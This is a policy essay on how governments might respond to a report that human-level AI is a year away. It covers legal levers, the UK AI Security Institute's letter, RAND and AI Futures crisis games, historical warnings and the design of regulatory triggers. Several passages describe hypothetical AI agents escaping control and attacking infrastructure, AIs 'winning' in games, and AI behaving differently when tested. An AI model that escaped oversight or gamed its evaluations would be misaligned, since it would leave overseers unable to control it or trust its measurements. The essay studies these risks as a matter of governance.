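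Government contracts are another source of pressure. An agency could refuse to buy from any lab that doesn't show inspectors its unreleased models. This works best on a lab that badly wants government business, but Anthropic and OpenAI now earn most of their money elsewhere.

Export controls are better suited to slowing foreign competitors than to slowing American labs. The Commerce Department can restrict sales of advanced chips abroad, and it could restrict the export of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rules can also affect research at home, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. Applying the rules this way could disrupt a lab within weeks, but it would remove researchers based on their nationality rather than the danger of their work.

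Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses. A company can delay complying for months by fighting a subpoena in court, although many would rather negotiate than be seen doing so. After METR's report, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version and anything else its executives know, and the commentator Mowshowitz backed the proposal.

The European Commission has the most explicit power over models themselves. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. The lab would lose customers but could still use the model to build the next one. A lab close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might even prefer to use the chips serving Europe for research.

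The US government also has an AI Futures Steering Committee, which the defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to create. The committee has to forecast the development of more advanced AI, including AGI, and recommend policy. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, almost three months after METR's. If human-level AI were a year away in November, Congress would have about nine months left to act on the report. The committee consists of defence officials, who may pay more attention to what AI can do for the armed forces and their adversaries than to how fast labs are automating their own work.

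### Washington

Trump opposed a slowdown from the start. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called talk of AI risks a hoax and warned that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win, according to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under this voluntary agreement, each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI risk. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". His choice of an intelligence chief suggests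 he saw AI at least partly as a matter of foreign competition.

Even without legal force, the accord's outside auditors might help officials learn about an acceleration months before the public. For that, the auditors would need access to internal models and the freedom to tell the government what they found. But a company that chooses its auditor and negotiates the auditor's access can also withhold the most important data, as Anthropic did on a few topics with METR.

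Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the labs in an Axios interview published on 3 October. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said, as quoted in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). When the interviewer mentioned that executives were asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

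Bessent has a point, since the labs kept releasing models while warning about them. But he ignores their stated reason for wanting a law, which is that a lab that slows down alone loses its lead to labs that don't. It is also not quite true that the people raising the alarm had no solutions. By then Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination and international agreements. These may be inadequate or harmful, but the administration rejected international agreements, the only one of the three that governments had to carry out themselves.

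Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit building or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until the government had safety rules, and create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. Common Dreams reports that after Alexandr Wang's post about superintelligence on 22 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress couldn't wait until 2027 to act, and Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause development. That majority takes its seats in January. Trump could veto any bill it passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

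The accord and the Super Intelligence Force came before METR's report, so with them the US government was reacting to incidents and public alarm rather than to a measurement. The forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thinks the government would take serious action only after a much worse incident.

If he is right, any response would probably come too late. Suppose there is a 40% chance in a given year of an incident bad enough to prompt a response, equally likely at any time, and the government then needs six months to put that response into effect. Only an incident in the first half of the year would leave enough time, and the chance of one is about 23%. So there would be about a 77% chance that no new policy is in force by the end of the year.

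### London and the AI Security Institute's letter

British politicians were asking whether voluntary promises were enough well before METR's report. On 4 September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the government about the attack on Hugging Face. The chair asked whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate and whether the government was considering new legal requirements. At the end of September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called testing "good but clearly insufficient". He was still mainly worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models exceeding their instructions. Ahmed quotes him as saying that it would take "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to turn these into a threat to human existence.

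The AI Security Institute (2026) then gave the prime minister a starker assessment. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set it out in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. They wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

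The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. They thought automation could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. At Anthropic, AI already played a substantial part in more than 90% of research work, but the company had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, those agents would have cost about twice the researchers' pay in September, excluding pay in shares.

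These figures illustrate the letter's argument about partial automation. A researcher who spent all eight hours of the day checking six days' worth of agents' work would have 80 minutes for each day's worth. Researchers also have other work to do, so labs will increasingly use AI to check AI. A mistake that the checking system misses can carry over into the next generation of models, which may then do the checking. This danger doesn't depend on AI matching people at everything, so a government could reasonably worry about it even if it doubted that human-level AI was a year away.

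The letter adds less evidence for the one-year claim than its source might suggest. Much of its data came from the same companies' estimates of their own work that forecasters had already used, and its authors accept that they don't know when or by how much progress will speed up. They also say that a shortage of computing power or training data, or AI's trouble with ambiguous results, could slow it down. The institute's measurements are more independent. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could do by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. But these tasks are also well defined, and AI is unusually good at cybersecurity.

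Burnham read out the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" he wants other countries to agree on: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He had already asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research.

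The measures with legal force or money behind them mostly deal with cyberattacks. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions days earlier, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. These steps would be useful whatever happened to AI research, but none of them requires a lab to slow down, submit a model for testing or reveal how fast its research is going. The new standards the institute is drafting for labs will be voluntary.

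Burnham's main plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 countries will sign when he hosts their summit in November 2027. If human-level AI was exactly a year away when METR reported, it would arrive that same month. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long, and promised the institute would publish details of international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026.

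Burnham's plan faces considerable diplomatic obstacles. He wants to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Brown used Britain's G20 presidency to organise a response to the financial crisis, according to a Politico analysis retold by the Greek news site Enikos. One official described the plan as something like "a coalition of the willing". Burnham still needs the United States and China to agree to it, and Ahmed cites reports that the White House had warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to global rules. Politico's sources expected him to begin with private talks rather than press the matter in Miami.

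### The unredacted report

Parliament also tried to get the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused a week later, for the same commercial and safety reasons McCandlish had given in November. White added that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still weighing secrecy against letting others verify METR's work.

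Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. He also thought Anthropic's explanation strengthened the worry that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

His argument about confidentiality is strong, because Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the material on similar terms. There is a real risk of a leak if a dozen politicians and their advisers have copies, but Anthropic could let a few of them read the report in a secure room, or show it to the AI Security Institute and let the institute advise the committee. Byrne has few ways to compel disclosure, because a Commons committee can order people to produce documents but has little power to punish those who refuse, and the decision-makers at Anthropic are in California.

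Congress is in a better position to get the report, since Anthropic is an American company and courts can enforce a congressional subpoena. Getting it would probably require a committee chair who wanted to put political effort into the question, and January's change of majority makes such a chair more likely.

### China

The United States and China have talked about AI risks without agreeing to limit development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China referred to the dialogue simply as an AI dialogue.

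A week after the announcement, Axios still described the warning system as something the United States planned to propose. Stan reports that Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with Vice Premier He Lifeng, along with the risk that terrorists or other groups might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. These dangers threaten both governments, whichever is ahead. Trump had meanwhile said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

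An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American lab's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise mistake this for a deliberate attack. It would not help either government learn that the other's labs were close to automating their research. A government that discovered this would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Reasons to hold back

Some people who oppose strong government action doubt that human-level AI is close. They can point to weak results on judgment tasks, the modest effects of AI outside the labs, and redactions that prevent lawmakers from checking the most important evidence. A law written now could impose heavy obligations based on a badly chosen measurement. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell self-improvement from ordinary AI development, and a regulator would need an answer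 that labs couldn't easily get around. AI already helps with nearly all research at Anthropic, so a rule covering any use of AI to improve AI would apply to almost everything the company does.

This is a good argument against a halt but a poor one against disclosure. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, the full data would help show that, so sceptics should want governments to see them.

Others think AI may advance very quickly and want the United States to develop the most advanced AI first. "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," Bessent told Axios, adding that Chinese models can be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lack guardrails. On this view, strong evidence that human-level AI was a year away would be a reason to speed up development.

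How much of their lead American labs would lose by slowing down depends on whether Chinese labs have accelerated too. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range, and both sides are advancing at the same pace. If the Americans halved their speed, the Chinese would gain half a month every month and catch up in a year and a half. But suppose American labs now advance twice as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, while Chinese labs still advance at the old pace. The American lead then grows by a month every month, and American labs could halve their speed without losing any of it.

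So the finding of acceleration, which makes the one-year claim more believable, may also make a slowdown less risky, but only if the acceleration is real across American labs and absent in China. Chinese researchers can also use AI to do research, partly with models they have studied or copied from American companies, and no organization like METR has measured their progress.

### What they might do

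Governments have at least six plausible responses to strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away, and they could combine several of them.

| Response | What it requires | Evidence likely to bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing | Reports that experts dispute or can't check |
| Voluntary terms | Labs willing to sign | A credible outside report, or public alarm |
| Mandatory pacing | A law, and inspectors in every leading lab | The same acceleration at several labs, or a serious incident |
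| Takeover of a lab | Legal authority, and staff who stay | A demonstration of a SAR, or the theft of a very capable model |
| Race | Money, chips and electricity | Signs that a foreign rival is close |
| Deal with rivals | Shared fear, and a way to check compliance | An incident that hurts both sides, or evidence both can verify |

Waiting is sensible if better evidence will arrive soon, and some might. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, and METR could repeat its measurement. But a government can wait indefinitely for slightly better evidence unless it chooses its threshold for acting in advance, as Grace recommends. So far, neither the US nor the UK government has publicly tied a particular response to a particular measurement.

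Voluntary terms are the most likely immediate response because governments in both capitals have already chosen them. They are politically easy and can give officials better information. But the lab most willing to take risks can ignore them, and that lab may also be the closest to automating its research.

Mandatory pacing would fix this by binding every lab. The most specific version is Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which White pointed out to Byrne. For the United States to pass such a law in 2027, either Trump would have to change his mind or many Republicans would have to vote against him. An accident might lead to that. A second measurement at OpenAI or Google that matched METR's would strengthen the argument, but probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

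A government might also take control of a lab, most likely on grounds of national security. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so an outright seizure would face a serious legal challenge. A president could instead make a lab give government work priority, station security officers in its buildings or classify some of its research. These steps could make the model harder to steal, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to find out how advanced it was. Researchers could also resign, which would make the lab much less valuable. Because taking control would carry a large legal and political risk, officials would probably need private proof that the lab's AI could already do most of its research.

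Racing to build human-level AI first would take the least persuasion, because it continues what the United States is already doing. The government could help labs get electricity and chips, tighten export controls and avoid new rules. Racing would make sense if being first mattered a great deal and the winner could control what it had built. The AI Security Institute's letter casts doubt on the second condition, and without control a country would gain very little from being first.

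A deal with China would address the fear of losing, but each side would want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much power as a city, and governments could count the chips inside them. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were serving customers or training a new model. Fithian has called for labs to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international halt. Stopping first would keep AI from improving during the talks, but it would also give up some of the negotiators' leverage.

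## Crisis exercises and past warnings of sudden change

Officials have practised some of these choices in crisis games. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, runs a long series of these games called Infinite Potential. One scenario in the series starts with something close to the claim that human-level AI is a year away.

### Rehearsing the decision

A RAND game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, in a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, they recommend a response, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Note-takers record what the players argued about, which powers they lacked and which plans they wished someone had written. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games on nine scenarios, according to Girven,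 who works on the series. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games that used the scenario closest to the one-year claim. Players first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

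Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A president's advisers could therefore make different recommendations depending on whether they meant a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or AI that can do every office job. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response that would be too fast for the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

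*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials. The serving officials included political appointees and civil servants. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

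In the first round, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to contain it. They also found that the government had no good way to shut down only the dangerous machines, no detailed plan for doing so and too little ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model. AI companies had much of the necessary expertise.

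Other RAND games dealt with slower crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to act, and state officials might have had to respond without clear communication with Washington. Players in another 26 games, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment systems could cope. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that legislators approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect when job losses cross a threshold.

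Canada's government has rehearsed too. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that exercise. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA held the government's first AI security exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours practising sharing information about an attack on an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

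AI labs also run their own exercises. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites Axios reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power supplies. They are also discussing how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable.

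### Games about the race itself

In two other series, players take the parts of governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The older is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to make them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of the race. The evidence is mainly the experience of the people who ran the games, who may remember the dramatic ones best.

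The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise can last more than six hours. Players take the roles of governments, labs and the AI, whose goals are drawn at random from a range that includes harmless and dangerous ones. In one game, a US president who was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China's leaders were the competent and worried ones, the American government behaved as people expect it to, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, so its leaders' concern achieved less.

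### What these results are worth

Games are good at exposing missing powers and plans. If none of the experienced officials in a game knows of a plan to shut down compromised machines, the government has a problem even if the scenario never happens. These findings still need checking afterwards, because two thirds of the players in the Robot Insurgency games were analysts. An analyst playing the treasury secretary may not know about a plan that the Treasury already has.

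Games can't show how likely an outcome is. Suppose all four Robot Insurgency groups had recommended the same response. Even if only 47% of all such groups would recommend it, there would be a 5% chance of that result. The result would also describe only how people act in a two-hour game, where they have no voters, donors or shareholders to answer to.

Designers also settle much of the result in advance. The two AI Futures games differed in which government took the danger seriously, and that assumption may account for most of the difference in outcome. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in the Robot Insurgency scenario, and some of its funding came from donors concerned about AI risk, though it says donors have no influence on its findings. Adding up RAND's game totals may count some games twice, because *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across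 Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games and one of its scenarios appears in the report on economic disruption.

The biggest gap in these exercises is how the crises begin. The Robot Insurgency players start with 26 deaths and later learn for certain, from a briefing, who was responsible. METR's report involved no deaths, its conclusions were uncertain, and readers couldn't see its best evidence. Even in the Two Moonshots scenario, a company declares that it has AGI and asks for help. RAND could fill this gap with a game in which players receive a redacted report, the lab declines to share the rest, and experts disagree about whether anything unusual is happening. It would be most useful to record whether the players made any decision.

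### From a letter to a bomb programme

Governments faced a warning of this kind in 1939. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that each split might set off others in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. It warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked achievable and that a bomb was conceivable, though much less certain, and might be too heavy to carry by air.

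Roosevelt received the letter on 11 October and appointed a small committee, which approved $6,000 for materials. That was a reasonable amount to spend on finding out more, but American work then moved slowly for two years.

British work on an atomic bomb sped up after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in early 1940 that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, instead of tonnes of ordinary uranium. The estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it gave other physicists a number to check. A committee code-named MAUD spent over a year checking it and concluded in July 1941 that about 11 kilograms would make a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tons of TNT, that Britain could have one by the end of 1943, and that a plant to make the material would cost about £5 million.

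Winston Churchill approved a programme about six weeks later. The American committee had received the British findings too, but its chairman, Lyman Briggs, had locked them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew from Britain in August and began to press American scientists directly. On 9 October, after a briefing by his science adviser Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt authorised a serious effort to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost.

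The MAUD committee persuaded both leaders although its forecast was poor. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, a year and a half late, and the American project cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the committee's estimate for its plant. The report was credible because it set out the amount of material, the method of separating it and the expected explosion, and other scientists could test each step. Szilard and Einstein had said only that a bomb was possible, and had relied on their reputations to be believed.

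METR's report has many more numbers than Einstein's letter, but none of them is a known threshold like critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. Nobody can calculate how much faster AI must make research before a SAR exists. The physicists had an agreed theory, so they could work out from a few measurements what a bomb would require.

Governments acted on MAUD's evidence even though it was secret, because the people who had to decide could see it. Members of Parliament and Congress can't yet see METR's evidence. But the fission case offers little evidence about whether governments would restrain a technology. Britain was already at war and feared a German bomb, so strong evidence led it to build one as fast as it could. A government that expected a similar advantage from human-level AI might also rush to build it.

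### January to March 2020

The goal with Covid-19 was to stop the virus, and the evidence reached everyone almost at once. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and China closed off Wuhan on 23 January. On 30 January, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency, its highest formal alarm at the time.

Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, 39 days after the alarm. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, France's lockdown began on 17 March, and Britain announced its own on 23 March, 53 days after the alarm. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about 1,500-fold in 53 days. An independent panel that reviewed the response later called February 2020 a lost month.

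The WHO's declaration had two weaknesses. Its experts had not agreed on how many cases or affected countries would justify it, and a week earlier they had been split over whether to make it. It also didn't commit governments to much. The WHO asked them to prepare to find, isolate and trace cases, but advised against restricting travel or trade. Many European governments acted only after they saw hospitals in northern Italy fill up.

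South Korea's officials had no better evidence than European ones, but the country did better because it had prepared. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its rules so that officials could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. It approved its first Covid test on 4 February, five days after the WHO's alarm.

The 2020 pandemic is a poor guide to AI mainly because its harm was visible. Doctors could count the sick and the dead, a test could confirm each case, and people knew that keeping apart would slow the virus. Faster AI research at a lab would cause no such visible harm, and the first outsiders to notice may be a few evaluators. AI companies also build the technology, hope to sell it and control the data on how fast it is advancing, while no company was in that position with the virus. Governments that waited until hospitals were full in 2020 would probably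 wait longer to act on evidence they can't see.

### An asteroid with a 1% chance

The warning system for asteroids worked much as its designers intended in the case of asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile reported the asteroid on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, had long agreed to warn governments whenever an asteroid larger than about 10 metres had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The estimated chance for 2024 YR4 passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put it at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across and could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

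IAWN began to coordinate the warning only once three centres that calculate orbits, in the United States and Europe, agreed that the odds had passed 1%. In the preceding weeks they had compared results, questioned doubtful observations and worked out why their answers differed. The United Nations then alerted all its member states, the first time it had done so under this system, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

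IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that the network had also decided to send another notice if the odds rose above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or fell below 1%. The real asteroid interrupted an exercise by a separate group of space agencies, which would plan any mission to deflect an asteroid. That group met and decided it was too early to start planning one. IFLScience reports that the group had its own trigger, an asteroid larger than 50 metres.

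The odds of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later they were 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) withdrew the warning on 24 February. It is normal for the odds to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth on the line. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once more observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost nothing.

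The network had told governments to expect this, explaining in its first notice that the odds could climb to 20% or so but would more likely drop below 1% again. At odds of 1.3%, about 76 of every 77 such warnings should end in a miss, so withdrawing this one didn't mean the system had failed. If METR's next measurement shows slower progress, people will probably call its first report a false alarm, unless METR says beforehand which results would not surprise it.

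The asteroid was easier to assess and prepare for than the AI claim in almost every way. Astronomers agree on how gravity works, and telescopes in many countries can check each other's measurements. No company could withhold data on the asteroid's orbit, and observing it didn't change its path, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Governments also had almost eight years before the possible impact, compared with one year in the AI claim.

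### How long the warnings took

| Warning | Start | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein–Szilard letter | Dated August 1939 | Roosevelt authorises a serious effort, October 1941 | 26 months |
| MAUD report | July 1941 | Churchill approves a programme, August 1941 | 6 weeks |
| WHO's Covid alarm | 30 January 2020 | National lockdowns in Italy, France and Britain | 39 to 53 days |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Odds pass 1%, 27 January 2025 | Warning to governments, 29 January 2025 | 2 days |

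The asteroid row measures only how quickly a notice went out, which is much easier than starting a bomb programme or closing a country's schools. The other rows still give an idea of how much time a one-year warning about AI would leave to act. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow by about a third during a delay as long as Britain's in 2020, and about 90-fold during one as long as Roosevelt's. The first delay would leave most of the year to act, while the second would end more than a year after human-level AI was expected.

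### What a trigger for AI would need

A trigger has to measure something that matters for the decision. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. For the one-year claim, the best candidates are how fast a lab's models improve, how much AI contributes to that pace, and how AI-only teams compare with the lab's best researchers.

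The asteroid network also matched the cost of its response to each level of risk. A version for AI, with illustrative levels, might look like this.

| Finding | Response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator finds a lab's models improving at twice an agreed earlier pace | The government receives the full evidence in confidence, and a second evaluator checks it | The second evaluator finds a pace well below double |
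| Both find a doubling and attribute most of it to AI | All frontier labs open their internal models to evaluators; legislators vote on a law drafted beforehand | Two later measurements show that the pace has fallen back |
| AI-only teams match a lab's best researchers in a blind comparison | Limits on using new models to build their successors take effect | The lab meets safety conditions set in advance |

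The first response is small enough to justify on weak evidence, but the last would need much stronger evidence. Legislators would have to approve the later responses in advance, as RAND recommends for emergency spending and as South Korea did for tests. Otherwise the trigger would only start a debate about what to do.

The rule must also specify which number counts. METR's estimate was 1.9 or 1.4 depending on whose models it included, so people who wanted to act and people who wanted to wait could each choose the figure that suited them. Setting the baseline and the calculation method before the next measurement would prevent this.

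Measurement error would cause both false alarms and missed ones. METR's 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, implies that an evaluator measuring a lab with a true pace of 1.6 would report 2 or more about 8% of the time. If the true pace were 2.5, the evaluator would miss it equally often by reporting less than 2. With two evaluators whose errors are independent, the rule can be set to reduce false alarms but miss more real cases, or the reverse.

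| Rule | False alarm at a true pace of 1.6 | Miss at a true pace of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 8% | 8% |
| Either of two reports a doubling | 15% | 1% |
| Both report a doubling | 1% | 15% |

A request for confidential evidence should therefore need only one of the evaluators, and a restriction on research should need both. But two evaluators working from the same scores supplied by the same lab would often make the same mistake, so the second would add little. The three orbit centres also shared observations, but those came from telescopes all over the world. AI evaluators would have to run some tests themselves on a lab's internal models to come close to having such independent sources of data.

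Unlike asteroids, labs can change their behavior in response to being measured. A company near the threshold could withhold its strongest model, improve its scores on tests that don't count toward the threshold, or delay an evaluator's visit. The simplest protection is to treat a lab that refuses access as if it had crossed the first threshold, so that hiding a result brings the same scrutiny as reporting it. Governments would also have to control the thresholds, since a lab that writes its own can revise them, as Anthropic did twice in 2026.

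A warning needs to go to a specific person or office that is required to pass it on. The asteroid notice went to a UN office that informs every member state. The British findings of 1941 went to an official who locked them in his safe. No international body has an equivalent duty for AI, and creating one would take longer than a year. But Britain and the United States could each name an official who must be told within days if the first threshold is crossed, and could test the arrangement in a two-hour exercise before they need it.
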